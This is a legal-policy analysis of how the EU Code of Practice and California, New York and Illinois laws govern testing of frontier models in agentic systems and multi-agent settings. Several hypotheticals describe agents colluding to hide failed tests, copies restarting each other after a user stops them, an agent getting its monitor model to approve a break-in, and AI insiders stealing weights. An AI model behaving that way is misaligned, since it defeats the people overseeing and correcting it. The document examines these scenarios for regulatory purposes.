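Once the model is on the market, Measure 3.5 requires the signatory to monitor it inside the signatory's own systems, including those used only internally. A model used for purely internal processes can be exempt from counting as placed on the market, but the European Commission explains that this exception is not available for a model with systemic risk. A provider that puts into service an internal coding agent built on such a model may therefore have placed the model on the market.

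To learn about customers' systems, the signatory can choose among methods such as bug bounties, incident forms and log analysis. A provider that runs the model on its own servers can learn a good deal from the requests it receives, but one that has published the parameters may have to rely on public forums and researchers.

Measure 10.1 repeats much of Annex XI's wording on software components, but it refers explicitly to how the model "is integrated into AI systems" and limits the description to what the signatory is aware of. The signatory must keep this description for at least ten years after placing the model on the market and give it to the AI Office on request.

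### One model in three set-ups

Suppose a provider tests a new model on 50 hacking tasks in a practice network. Its framework sets a tier at 50% success with a ten-point safety margin, so the provider treats any score of 40% or more as reaching the tier. The provider plans to sell API access and its own coding agent, which will have a browser and a code runner and stop after 30 minutes. Rivals already sell agents built on similar models that work overnight. The scores here are invented.

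| Set-up | Tasks completed | Does the Code demand this test? |
|---|---|---|
| The model alone, answering in text | 5 of 50 (10%) | Not by name, and it would not be enough on its own |
| With a browser and a code runner, for up to 30 minutes | 19 of 50 (38%) | Yes, because the provider plans this use |
| With the same tools, for up to 12 hours | 29 of 50 (58%) | Yes, unless the provider can exclude such use and attackers could not achieve it either |

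The first test is a useful baseline because the Model Report must compare scores across test settings. But a provider that ran only this test would badly underestimate its model.

The second test matches the provider's own product and places the model just below the tier. If the provider ran no further tests, it might release the model with lighter safeguards than the model needs.

The provider might try to avoid the third test by putting a 30-minute limit on its API too. That would help to exclude long runs by ordinary customers, but a patient attacker could restart the model every half hour and give it notes on its progress. If the provider's own scenario includes such an attacker, the duty to match misusers' abilities still requires something close to the long test.

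One pass through the third test could take up to 600 hours of running time. Appendix 3.4 accommodates such demands by requiring that evaluation teams have enough computing power for "sufficiently long" runs, parallel runs and repeats.

At 58%, the model has reached the tier. The framework must describe the safeguards needed at each tier, so reaching one does not automatically stop the release. The provider would put the safeguards for this tier in place and test them under attack. It could release the model only if it found the remaining risk acceptable.

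The Code does not require the provider to try every combination of tools or test the finished coding agent as a separate product. An agent with special access to one customer's files might behave in ways that none of the three tests reveals.

### A stronger system from an unknown customer

After release, a security firm that the provider has never heard of buys API access and adds specialised attack tools, a database of known software flaws and a memory that keeps notes from week to week. The firm's system completes 43 of the 50 tasks.

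The provider has not necessarily broken any commitment. It did not plan this integration, and Appendix 3.2 covers integrations with similar models only if the signatory knows of them. But if published research had already shown that long-term memory greatly improves hacking agents, the provider should have tried something similar before release, because signatories must use at least state-of-the-art elicitation.

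Once the provider learns of this change in integration, it may have to update its Model Report. The provider might cut off the firm's access to the model or restrict access for everyone. It would need to test the model with comparable software, but would not have to obtain the firm's own.

It is harder for a provider to find out about the systems other companies build with its model. Under Annex XII of the Act, the provider must tell these companies what types of system they can build the model into, how it works with outside software and what uses are acceptable. To get information back from them, Samwald and colleagues suggest in recital (e) that signatories may enter into agreements with these companies. Signatories must tell them about any direct channels for reporting serious incidents, but a report may arrive only after the harm has occurred.

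### Whether a provider can foresee downstream systems

A provider might object that this is too demanding, because thousands of firms may build on its model, often in ways they keep secret, and no test can cover products that don't exist yet. It might add that the customer chooses the tools and permissions and so should assess the result.

The Code limits the duties, so no signatory has to predict a particular customer's product. Recital (b) covers only what is "reasonably foreseeable", Appendix 3.2 limits the comparison with similar models to integrations the signatory knows of, and Measure 10.1 is separately limited to what the signatory is aware of.

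This is a fair answer to the objection about individual products, but the objection is much weaker against common kinds of system. A provider can be almost certain that someone will give its model a browser and a tool for running code, even though it can't know that a hospital will connect the model to the pharmacy's ordering software.

The reply can reward ignorance. Foreseeability is an objective test, so a provider that never looked can still fail it. But where a duty depends on actual knowledge, a provider that avoids learning about its customers' systems has less to match in its tests and less to record. The duty to monitor the model reduces this incentive, and the provider must match misusers in its tests however little it knows about its customers. Some incentive remains, because the Code lists methods for monitoring other companies' systems only as examples.

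Providers that have not signed the Code can raise the objection more easily, because they must comply with Article 55 and the documentation requirements in Annex XI, and neither specifies how closely the tests must match the expected use.

### Supervision after the Digital Omnibus

The Digital Omnibus on AI, which amended the AI Act in July 2026, gives the AI Office exclusive competence to supervise an AI system when the same company makes both the system and the model inside it (European Union, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, 2026). The rule also applies when separate makers belong to the same undertaking, for example as companies in one corporate group. It took effect on 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation introducing AI Office's exclusive competence*.

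The AI Office's exclusive competence does not cover systems related to products under certain EU product laws, such as those on medical devices, or high-risk systems for critical infrastructure or the administration of justice. It also excludes some systems provided by police forces, border authorities and financial institutions.

The AI Office also supervises any AI system that is, or is part of, an online platform or search engine the Commission has designated as very large under the Digital Services Act, regardless of who made the model.

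The Omnibus changes who checks these systems but adds no duty to assess them for systemic risk. The Act's duties on high-risk systems begin in December 2027 at the earliest. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) reports that, under draft Commission guidelines, a system counts as high-risk if its provider presents it as broadly applicable and does not exclude high-risk uses. A coding agent advertised for any kind of work might therefore count as high-risk, but the resulting duties would not necessarily lead anyone to measure how well it can hack.

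The new powers could still improve the assessment of models. The AI Office can order a company to give it access to a system and explain how it works, and can inspect the company's premises in the EU. The EU restricts the use of this information to the purposes of the AI Act, which include Article 55. The AI Office could apparently compare a provider's coding agent with the assumptions in its Model Report. For example, it could question a report that assumed 30-minute runs if the agent routinely runs all night.

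The security firm's system is not covered by this arrangement because the firm did not make the model. A national authority would supervise the system, and the AI Office would supervise only the model inside it.

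## Assessing interaction with other models under the EU Code

A model built into a system may interact with other models or AI systems, including other copies of itself, by acting on, with or against them. The Code mentions interaction several times as a possible cause of risk, but no measure requires a signatory to run its model with others and observe the result. A signatory may still have to assess interaction, because it must analyse how an identified risk could occur. Its practical options depend largely on who made the other models.

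### Where the EU texts mention other models

Article 55 of the Act requires providers to assess the sources of systemic risk but doesn't list any. Recital 110 refers to "interaction and tool use" without specifying what a model might interact with, and a recital doesn't create a duty by itself. Samwald and colleagues cite the recital as part of the legal basis for Commitment 2 of the Code, under which signatories identify risks. The Code itself refers to other models for several purposes.

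| Provision of the Code | What it mentions | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|
| Appendix 1.2.2 | Risks that can trigger other systemic risks or chain reactions | Helps a signatory judge whether a risk is systemic |
| Appendix 1.3.2, points 9 and 10 | "Colluding", mis-coordination or conflict with other AI models or systems | Potential sources to consider when identifying risks |
| Appendix 1.3.3, points 1 and 12 | Access to other models as tools, and interactions with other models or systems | Potential sources to consider when identifying risks |
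| Measure 3.1 | Market analysis of what other models can do | An example of how to meet a firm duty to gather information |
| Measure 5.1 | Techniques for "safe ecosystems of AI agents" | An example of a safeguard |
| Commitment 7 | One Model Report for several models | Optional |
| Measure 7.1 | Use of the model to develop, oversee or evaluate models | Firm, but only a duty to describe that use |
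| Appendix 4.4 | Theft or sabotage by AI models inside the company | A firm duty to protect against it |

The Code does not define colluding, mis-coordination or conflict. Two agents might collude by hiding a failed test from their user. They might mis-coordinate if each assumes the other has backed up a database and one then deletes it. They might conflict by repeatedly reversing each other's changes to a server until it crashes.

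The Code classes these three as propensities, meaning tendencies of a model. "Interactions" in Appendix 1.3.3 is broader because it covers harm that can occur even if no model has a bad tendency. For example, the agent that writes a password to a shared log may only be keeping good records.

The glossary also prevents a signatory from ignoring small models. In the Code, "model" normally means a general-purpose model with systemic risk, but "AI model" includes every kind of model. The entries on collusion, conflict and interaction all use "AI model", so they cover a partner model trained with far less than 10^25 FLOP.

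Appendix 4.4 is the firmest provision in the table. Its definition of insider threats includes AI models with access to sensitive company resources. A developer that uses an agent to help build its next model must therefore guard against the agent stealing that model's parameters or sabotaging its training. The listed protections include isolating models from other computers and checking training data for tampering, though a signatory may replace them with others that achieve the same aim. The protections cover only this kind of interaction, and the appendix does not require a test of how the two models behave together.

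### The four specified risks

Appendix 1.4 defines the four risks that every signatory must assess:

- Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk comes from enabling attacks or accidents, for example by making such weapons much easier to develop or more destructive.
- Loss of control means that humans can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Possible causes include deception, self-replication and a model creating or improving other AI models on its own.
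- Cyber offence means enabling large-scale, sophisticated attacks, including attacks on critical infrastructure.
- Harmful manipulation means enabling someone to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers, for example through personalised persuasion.

The Code does not list interaction between models as a separate risk alongside its four. This is reasonable because interaction is a way for harm to occur rather than a type of harm. Agents that pass each other stolen passwords add to the risk of cyber offence, and agents that restart each other after a shutdown add to the risk of losing control. But the omission means that a signatory could assess all four risks at length using only tests of a single agent.

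In *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (AI Frontiers, 2025), written when the Code came out, Henry Papadatos called the Code's list of four risks a significant improvement because no company's framework then covered all four comprehensively. His criticisms concerned models used only inside companies, the discretion companies retain and weak enforcement. He did not discuss interaction with other models.

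### From a possible source to a duty

On a narrow reading, the Code requires signatories to do very little about interaction with other models. Appendix 1.3 describes its entries as "non-exhaustive, potential systemic risk sources" for the purpose of identifying risks. A signatory could consider the entry on interaction and conclude that interaction adds no systemic risk. It would still have to describe its identification process in the Model Report, but it would not have to run a test with several agents.

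The structure of Measure 2.1 gives the narrow reading some further support. Signatories compile a list of possible risks, analyse the nature and sources of each, and decide which are systemic. The measure then adds the four specified risks separately. A signatory could therefore argue that it did not have to examine the sources of loss of control, because that risk was included automatically.

The stronger reading relies on what a signatory must do after identifying a risk. Suppose the vendor of the coding agent identifies interaction as a source of loss of control. It must then write appropriate scenarios under Measure 2.2. In one, thirty copies of the agent could keep restarting each other after the user tries to stop them.

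The vendor must then evaluate the model with methods appropriate to the risk. These must include open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour and emergent properties (effects that appear only when the parts operate together). Samwald and colleagues mention simulations as one possible method. Testing one agent alone would hardly suit this scenario, since a single agent has no copies to restart it.

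The next step is risk modelling, which must build on the scenarios and trace the steps from the model to the harm. The vendor would have to consider how one copy detects that another has stopped, what permissions it needs to restart the other copy, and whether a human would notice. The vendor must then estimate the probability and severity of the harm. A rating such as "moderate" is enough, so the lack of precise figures for groups of agents doesn't excuse the vendor from making an estimate.

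The stronger reading also answers the argument from the structure of Measure 2.1. Risk modelling must be at least state of the art for all four specified risks, and an analysis of how humans might lose control of an agent would be hard to defend if it ignored the agent's interaction with other agents. The rule that signatories must interpret the Code by its purpose supports this too. Under recital (g), signatories should project current adoption rates forward when identifying risks, even if the data are incomplete. As companies run more agents together, a signatory will find it harder to justify leaving interaction out of its assessment.

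This reading is more convincing, but the signatory still has considerable control over the result because it writes the scenarios. If every scenario involves only one agent, the later steps will probably concern only one agent.

The AI Office can influence that choice, because signatories must take account of relevant information that it or the scientific panel gives them, directly or in public. If either body warned that agents were colluding, each signatory would have to consider the warning when compiling its list of risks. The AI Office could also rely on Article 55 directly, since following the Code does not conclusively prove compliance with the Act.

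### Copies of one model

Interactions between copies of the same model are the easiest to assess, because the provider has full access to the model and can run as many copies as its computing budget allows.

The entry on interactions could cover copies of a model even if they don't count as "other" AI models, because it also covers other AI systems and each copy may run in its own system. A signatory might argue that copies don't count as other models, since the Code treats even different versions as one model. Appendix 1.3.3 separately lists scalability, including running a model in parallel, as a possible source of risk.

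If the vendor's own product runs thirty copies of the model at once, that is a planned use, so the duty to match the expected use context applies. The vendor would need to test the model with software equivalent to the program that divides work among the copies. The Code mentions scaffolding and tools but not the number of copies, so the vendor might try to test with two or three. It would then have to explain why those results reliably predict how thirty behave.

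An invented example shows what single-agent tests can miss. Suppose an agent writes a password to a log in 1% of runs. An evaluator who runs one agent 50 times has about a 39% chance of seeing this, and might consider it harmless because no other agent reads the log. When 30 agents work on a job together, there is about a 26% chance that at least one logs a password, and the other 29 may be able to use it.

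Those figures assume that each agent behaves independently. But copies of one model have the same weaknesses, so an instruction that misleads one may mislead most of them. To find out how strongly the copies' mistakes are linked, the provider has to run them together.

### Different models from one provider

A provider also has full access to both models when an assistant uses one of the provider's models to plan a task and another to write the code. The provider may write a single Model Report for both if the assessment of one makes no sense without the other. This permission applies to models with systemic risk and does not require a joint test. The stronger reason to test the models together is that the provider plans to use them together.

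The Code comes closest to requiring providers to test two models together when one supervises the other. Suppose a provider uses a small model to monitor its coding agent and block suspicious commands. Appendix 3.3 requires the provider to test whether its safeguards work, and to test them more thoroughly the more its decision to accept the risk depends on them. The provider must also consider whether anyone or anything could circumvent or subvert them. If the agent can get the small model to approve a break-in, the safeguard has failed, and testing each model separately would probably not reveal this.

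Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a harder case, in which a capable agent is paired with a weaker model that has the biological knowledge the agent lacks. The weaker model may be below the EU threshold and need no Model Report, but the agent's provider should still consider it when assessing the agent, because it is an AI model with which the agent might interact. The provider might describe the danger in the agent's report even if the simplest remedy is a filter on the weaker model.

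### Models from several providers

Suppose an agent built on company A's model works with one built on company B's. Company A can buy access to B's released model, or download it if the parameters are public. It can also study the market to learn what B's model can do. But it usually cannot see B's parameters, unreleased versions or hidden reasoning. It also cannot read more of B's Model Report than the published summary. B can change its model the day after A finishes testing.

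The rules on safe reference models reflect this difference in access. Samwald and colleagues assume that a signatory has enough visibility into any model it developed itself. They assume the same for another company's model only if the signatory can obtain everything it would need for a full risk assessment, including the parameters.

B has no duty to give A any of this. In recital (e), signatories recognise the advantages of sharing evaluation methods and infrastructure, but the information-sharing agreements it suggests are optional. The recital mentions collaboration between model providers only as something signatories should help the AI Office encourage.

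Even with full access, A could not test every combination. If twenty models are in wide use, A's model can form 19 pairs and 171 groups of three with the others. Varying the versions, tools and numbers of copies would multiply these totals. A would have to choose a few models that its own is likely to interact with, and a signatory could reasonably argue that the Code requires no more, since the assessment duties it imposes are proportionate to the risk.

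The companies also decide separately what risk is acceptable. A might accept the risk from its model because it assumes B's agent will refuse harmful requests, while B makes the same assumption about A's agent. Neither company has to decide whether the pair is safe. The AI Office receives both Model Reports, so it could notice that each company is relying on the other and inform them both.

Some safeguards also need several companies to cooperate. The techniques for agent ecosystems in Measure 5.1 include ways to identify models, special communication protocols and tools for monitoring incidents. A protocol that helps agents recognise each other is of little use if only one company adopts it, but the Code lets each signatory decide whether to use such techniques.

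After a serious incident, a signatory must report the chain of events that led to it and any direct or indirect involvement of its model, but only to the best of its knowledge. If its agent acted on a message from another developer's agent, the signatory may know what the message contained but not why the other agent sent it.

### How the drafts treated interaction

The experts who wrote the Code published three drafts before the final version. The first appeared on 14 November 2024, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes first draft of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* (2024). A summary by the Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin shows that this draft already listed collusion with other AI models or systems as a source of risk.

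The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from December 2024, also listed mis-coordination, conflict and interactions with other models. Signatories would "commit to considering" these sources of risk when analysing the risks they had identified, so a signatory analysing cyber offence would have had to consider collusion. The final Code is weaker because it links the list only to identifying risks, which makes the narrow reading possible.

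The second draft also asked signatories to consider "single points of failures" caused by widespread reliance on a few models. If thousands of companies use copies of one model, the same fault could affect them all at once, even if the copies never communicate. The final Code does not mention this risk by name.

The drafters said they chose the main risks partly according to whether model providers could meaningfully assess them. Harm involving several companies' models is hard for any one provider to assess. This may help explain why interaction never became a risk that every signatory must assess, although the drafters did not give it as a reason.

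The safety section of the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (March 2025) contained two stronger provisions. It required every risk scenario to include the sources of the risk, based at least on the draft's own list. Measure II.4.10 also required larger signatories to share evaluation tools and best practices when this was necessary to assess or reduce the risk from their own models. The draft justified this duty by the effects of interaction, such as "possible chain reactions of incidents or malfunctioning". The sharing was meant especially for those assessing models that a signatory's own model could foreseeably interact with.

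This duty would have solved only part of the problem between companies A and B. Company B could have used A's methods to test its own model, but A would have gained no right to examine B's model or see B's results. The drafters stressed that they were not requiring anyone to share risk assessment data.

The final Code has no equivalent measure, so signatories have no specific commitment to work together in case their models might affect each other. Recital (e) still encourages them to share methods, but only for efficiency, and it no longer mentions interaction.

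The opening part of the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* also said that certain models used in agentic systems might eventually need an additional set of measures. The version published in July 2025 contains no such set.

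## What the US state laws tell a developer to assess

The California, New York and Illinois laws require a large frontier developer to publish a framework explaining how it assesses catastrophic risk, and then to follow it. They leave the method to the developer, whereas the EU Code sets standards for how a signatory must test. None of the three state laws requires a developer to test a model inside a system or alongside other models, so the framework may cover tools, customers' products and groups of agents, or leave them out.

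### The ten topics of a framework

All three statutes list the same ten topics for the framework. Davis Wright Tremaine describes the laws as "substantially harmonized" and considers them a de facto national standard because developers release their models nationwide. The table follows AGORA's copy of California's text.

| Topic | What the developer must explain | Unit |
|---|---|---|
| Standards | How it incorporates national and international standards and "industry-consensus best practices" | The company's conduct |
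| Capability thresholds | How it assesses "whether a frontier model has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk" | One model |
| Mitigations | How it applies safeguards based on those assessments | One model, by implication |
| Review | How it checks assessments and safeguards when deciding to "deploy a frontier model or use it extensively internally" | One model |
| Outside evaluators | How it uses third parties to assess risks and safeguards | None named |
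| Updates | How it revises the framework and decides when "its frontier models" are substantially modified | The framework, and each modified model |
| Cybersecurity | How it secures "unreleased model weights" | The numbers that make up the network |
| Incidents | How it identifies and responds to critical safety incidents | An event involving a frontier model |
| Governance | How it makes sure that staff carry out these processes | The company's conduct |
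| Internal use | How it assesses and manages risk from using "its frontier models" inside the company | The company's frontier models |

The core of the assessment therefore concerns the capabilities of one model at a time. The item on outside evaluators is less specific, since a developer could hire them to examine a model, a finished product or a set of filters. The transparency report must give "the extent to which" third parties were involved, which could apparently be zero.

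California and Illinois require a developer to describe how it "approaches" the ten topics, while New York requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" them. A developer that wrote only "we test our models for dangerous capabilities by appropriate methods" would probably not meet New York's requirement for detail.

A developer probably can't satisfy any of the three laws by stating that it does not assess its models. Each law defines a framework as documented protocols to "manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", so a document with no method of assessment would not meet the definition.

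The definitions also support an argument that developers should assess integration with other software. Catastrophic risk includes risk from a developer's "deployment" of a model, and deploying a model includes making it available for "combination with other software". If a company sells API access but its framework covers nothing that customers might connect to the model, it has arguably left out part of the risk from deployment. The argument is sound, but it would not force the company to run a test, and a paragraph of reasoning about customers' tools might be enough.

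The transparency report has the same limits, because a large developer has to summarise only the assessments it carried out "pursuant to" the framework and any other steps it took to follow the framework. If the framework provides only for tests in a chat window, the report need only summarise those. The Illinois General Assembly added a requirement that these summaries be machine-readable, to make claims about models easier to verify. That would help researchers compare many reports, but it does not require any further testing.

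### Risk from internal use

Developers often use a model before they sell it, and their own staff may give it access that no customer would get. A model that stays inside the company needs no transparency report, so the framework matters more for such models. It must explain how the developer reviews the risks before using a model "extensively" inside the company, though none of the laws defines "extensively". It must also cover the risk of "a frontier model circumventing oversight mechanisms".

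That risk is hard to assess by looking at a model alone. One such oversight mechanism is a small model that monitors the coding agent and blocks suspicious commands. The vendor could hardly judge whether the agent can get around this monitor without considering the two together. Of the ten topics, this one comes closest to requiring an assessment of a system, and even of interaction. The vendor could still choose to test one agent at a time, or do the whole assessment on paper.

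In California, a large developer must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use. It must do so every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses and communicates in writing. In New York, a developer can depart from the three-month schedule only if the state's office agrees. Illinois' wording is less clear but seems to require its agency's agreement too.

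The word "any" weakens the duty, because a developer that assessed nothing in a quarter would apparently have nothing to summarise. The developer's own framework determines how often it must do an assessment, so a developer that promised one assessment a year could send one useful summary a year.

All three states exempt these summaries from disclosure under their public records laws. California's Office of Emergency Services must report to the Legislature each year, but only on critical safety incidents. New York's office must also report yearly, starting in 2028, but it may include any information it considers relevant to the safety of frontier models, as long as the reports do not compromise trade secrets or security. It could report, for example, that several developers had found the same weakness in their internal agents.

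### What the laws say about systems, software and other models

A search of the statutes finds few terms related to integration or interaction. The Illinois column covers sections 5 to 17, which contain the definitions and the duties concerning frameworks, audits and incidents.

| Word | California | New York, as amended | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| "System" | In the definition of an AI model, in "system card", and in the opening findings | The same | Only in "system card" |
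| "Software" | In the definition of "deploy" and in an exception to catastrophic risk, which the whistleblower chapter repeats | In the definition of "deploy" and in the same exception | The same as New York |
| "Tool" | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| "Agent", in the sense of an AI agent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Interaction with other models | Absent | Absent | Absent |

California and Illinois encourage developers to report critical safety incidents involving foundation models that are not frontier models. These reports could bring a smaller model to a regulator's attention after an incident, but they don't affect what anyone tests beforehand.

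"Other software" might include another AI model, since a model is a kind of software. If so, connecting the vendor's agent to another company's agent would count as a combination under the definition of "deploy". Thirty copies of the vendor's own model would fit the phrase less naturally.

The most promising argument for a wider unit of assessment is still the phrase "machine-based system" in California's and New York's definition of an AI model. Both states also define a model weight as a parameter "in" a frontier model that "helps determine" its outputs. A lawyer might argue that if the weights only help determine the outputs, the model must also contain something else, such as its instructions or filters.

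The definition is unlikely to turn the duty to assess a model into a duty to assess a product. A foundation model must be trained on data, and the wording of both Acts also suggests that the duty is limited to models. The findings at the start of each Act warn that "advanced artificial intelligence systems" could have dangerous capabilities, but the duties that follow concern models. The legislators may, however, have treated the two words as synonyms.

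The argument is even weaker in Illinois, whose law defines "artificial intelligence" but not "artificial intelligence model". For "artificial intelligence", it uses the definition in another Illinois statute, the Digital Voice and Likeness Protection Act.

Even if a court accepted the wide definition, the effect would be limited. The vendor's own coding agent might then count as part of its frontier model, so the vendor would have to consider the agent's command line when assessing capabilities. But if a security firm bought API access and built its own hacking system, that would be a different machine-based system, and the vendor's duty probably would not extend to it.

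### The testing provision that New York dropped

New York once passed a law requiring developers to consider integration. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), in the version legislators passed in June 2025, required a written safety and security protocol before deployment. The protocol had to describe "in detail the testing procedure" for deciding whether a model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

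The procedure also had to evaluate whether that risk could increase if the model was misused, modified, run with "increased computational resources", "combined with other software", or used to create another frontier model, or if it evaded the control of its developer or user.

For the coding agent, this would have meant a procedure that accounted for command-line access and runs lasting all night instead of half an hour. The provision did not mention several agents working together, but a second agent might count as other software, and the clause about creating another frontier model concerned one way a model can act on another.

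Other parts of the 2025 version made the testing provision stronger:

- The developer had to record its tests and results in enough detail for third parties to replicate the procedure.
- "Deploy" included the developer's own use of a model, except for purposes such as training, development and evaluation. A company that wanted an agent to run its billing would have needed the protocol first, even if it never sold the model.
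- The attorney general could have sought up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one, ten times the present maximums.

The developer would still have designed the tests, and a weak procedure might have satisfied the wording. But the procedure would have had to cover combinations with other software.

The March 2026 amendments removed the provision. The bill, as printed by the New York State Senate (2026), repealed the whole 2025 article and replaced it with a new one. The nearest equivalent in the new article is the topic on thresholds, which concerns "whether a frontier model has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk". The new article does not mention extra computing resources or the creation of other models, and does not require developers to keep replicable test records.

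Legislators kept the phrase "combination with other software" in two definitions, but not the instruction to test for it.

California's SB 53 changed in a similar direction before it became law. The bill's successive digests on CalMatters show that a draft would have required a protocol describing "in specific detail" the testing procedures a developer used. The final version instead requires a framework describing how the developer approaches each topic.

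### How a framework binds the developer that wrote it

Suppose company A promises in its framework to test each new model in a chat window. Company B promises to test each one with access to a command line, and then with thirty copies working together. Both release a coding agent. Company A runs its chat tests, publishes the results and complies. Company B runs the command-line test but skips the one with thirty copies because it is behind schedule. It has broken its own framework, and California's attorney general could seek a penalty of up to $1 million, even though B tested its model more thoroughly than A did.

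A cautious lawyer at company B might therefore advise it to promise less and do the extra tests voluntarily. The main weakness of the design is that a duty to keep promises gives companies a reason to make vague ones. Its advantages are that legislators do not have to predict which tests will matter in two years, and a developer can add a new test without waiting for the law to change. Publication also lets customers, journalists and rivals see that company A tests only in a chat window.

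That scrutiny is limited because a developer may redact material to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years. A reader might learn that the developer tests its models "in agentic settings" without finding out which tools it used or how many agents it ran.

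Two provisions put some pressure on company A to test with tools. It has to explain how it incorporates industry-consensus best practices, so if testing with tools becomes the norm, it must at least describe its position on the practice. Signatories of the EU Code already have to run such tests, which would make it awkward for company A to claim that no norm exists. But company A could still describe its approach without adopting the practice.

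The ban on false or misleading statements is the more useful of the two. It applies to every frontier developer's statements about catastrophic risk from its models. If company A announced that its model could not carry out a cyberattack, but knew that customers' agents did so using a command line, the statement could be materially misleading even if every chat test was accurate. The ban exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. A company that had never looked at customers' agents would find it easier to show good faith, but perhaps not to show that its statement was reasonable.

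### Whether New York could require more by rule

New York's new office could partly make up for the lost provision. Section 1429 of the amended Act authorises it to adopt rules "to implement the provisions of this article as needed". The office may also consider "additional reporting or publication requirements" that would promote safety and transparency, such as requirements to provide information after a critical safety incident or to send frameworks to the office.

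These examples all concern disclosure, so a rule would fit the section well if it required each developer to state whether it tested a model with tools, for how long and with how many copies. It could be based on the power to require more reporting, or on the existing duty to describe "in detail" how the developer assesses capabilities. Company A would then have to state publicly that it had run no tests with a command line.

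A rule ordering company A to carry out those tests would be much easier to challenge. The Act doesn't require developers to test under particular conditions, so the rule would have no such requirement to implement, and the legislature had just repealed the closest thing to one. The office could argue that a framework without such tests fails to "assess" catastrophic risk, but a court might well conclude that the office was restoring by rule what legislators had removed.

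The office can also raise the matter with the legislature, because its yearly report must include any updates to the law it recommends. Illinois' agency must do the same from 2029.

### What verifiers examine under California's SB 813

In 2026, California passed a separate law on outside verification, SB 813, which began as a proposal to protect developers from lawsuits. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) describes an early version that would have given civil immunity for harm caused by "an AI model or application" if a private body certified it. A vendor could presumably have sought certification for its finished coding agent as well as for the model inside it. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, a later draft would have had a new state commission write standards for assessing "AI systems and models".

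Governor Gavin Newsom signed the final version and a companion law, AB 1405, on 9 September 2026. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026) explains that a covered audit assesses the controls, processes or systems "implemented for an AI system or model" and needed to comply with state law. An audit can therefore cover a product as well as a model, but it assesses the company's controls.

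The audits check compliance with existing state law, so an auditor checking compliance with SB 53 could hold a developer only to the tests in the developer's own framework, as in Illinois. Developers don't have to be audited, although Mondaq notes that an audit can help reduce liability for harm. AB 1405 requires auditors to register from 2029, and they can also seek a state credential as "independent verification organizations".

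*Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, quotes the bill's author warning about powerful AI systems "teamed with AI agents". But the definition of a covered audit that Mondaq gives does not mention agents or groups of systems.

Newsom went further in an executive order on 18 September. The order brought some of the two laws' deadlines forward by about a year and convened experts to recommend how to strengthen California's AI safety laws. It also raised the possibility of placing verification organisations inside frontier AI companies. Verifiers on site could watch a developer's agents operate together with their real tools and permissions, which they could not do by reading a framework. This is only a proposal so far, and a developer can comply with SB 53 without letting any outside verifier in.

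## Attributing catastrophic harm to one frontier model in US state law

A developer's framework under the state laws must cover "catastrophic risk", so the definition of that term limits what the developer must assess. California, New York and Illinois define it in almost identical words. The harm must be very large, arise from one incident, and involve a frontier model doing one of three listed things. The definition is fairly easy to apply when one model causes a disaster alone, but much harder when several models contribute or many smaller harms add up.

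### The definition phrase by phrase

AGORA's copy of the California statute defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer will "materially contribute" to the harm by developing, storing, using or deploying a frontier model. All four activities are the developer's own, but they can lead to harm by outsiders. For example, the developer's storage of a model's weights may have contributed to an attack by thieves who stole them, and its deployment of the model makes misuse by a customer possible.

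None of the laws defines "foreseeable" or "material". In ordinary legal usage, a risk is foreseeable if a reasonable company in the developer's position would expect harm of that general kind, even if it could not predict the details. A risk is material if it matters enough to affect a reasonable decision. The laws set no minimum probability, so a developer that saw a one-in-a-thousand chance of an attack killing 10,000 people would struggle to call the risk immaterial just because the attack was unlikely.

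The statute's phrase "materially contribute" is looser than "cause". The law firm Goodwin's summary, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), paraphrases the test as whether the developer's use of a model "could cause" the harm, but the statute does not require the model to be the main cause.

To be large enough, the harm must meet one of two thresholds: more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt, or property losses and damage above $1 billion. Deaths and serious injuries probably count together, so 30 deaths and 25 serious injuries would be enough. Casualties and property damage don't count together, so an incident with 40 deaths and $900 million in damage meets neither threshold. Property can be intangible, which might include data, but a fall in the value of equity doesn't count. If an attack destroyed $200 million of a bank's records and the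 bank's shares lost $5 billion in value, only the $200 million would count.

The incident must also involve a frontier model doing at least one of the following:

- giving expert-level help to create or release a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision
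- evading the control of its developer or user

SB 53 requires both harm of the specified size and one of the three kinds of conduct. The Future of Privacy Forum's summary of the law lists these as four separate items, so readers could conclude that any one of them is enough.

Human involvement matters only for the second kind of conduct. A model's expert help with a nerve agent counts even if a chemist does most of the work. But if a criminal closely supervises a model as it carries out a $3 billion cyberattack, the attack falls outside the definition unless the model also evades someone's control. A July 2025 draft of SB 53 was broader because, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, it covered a model's capacity to "conduct or assist in a cyberattack", whatever the human's role.

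Accidents are also difficult to classify because the statutes do not settle whether a model's state of mind matters. Murder and theft normally require a guilty state of mind. Suppose an agent misreads an instruction and shuts off a hospital's oxygen. One could argue that a human who did the same by mistake would not have committed a listed crime, so the accident counts only if the agent evaded control. One could also argue that "conduct" refers to the agent's outward actions, so its state of mind is irrelevant.

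### Three exclusions

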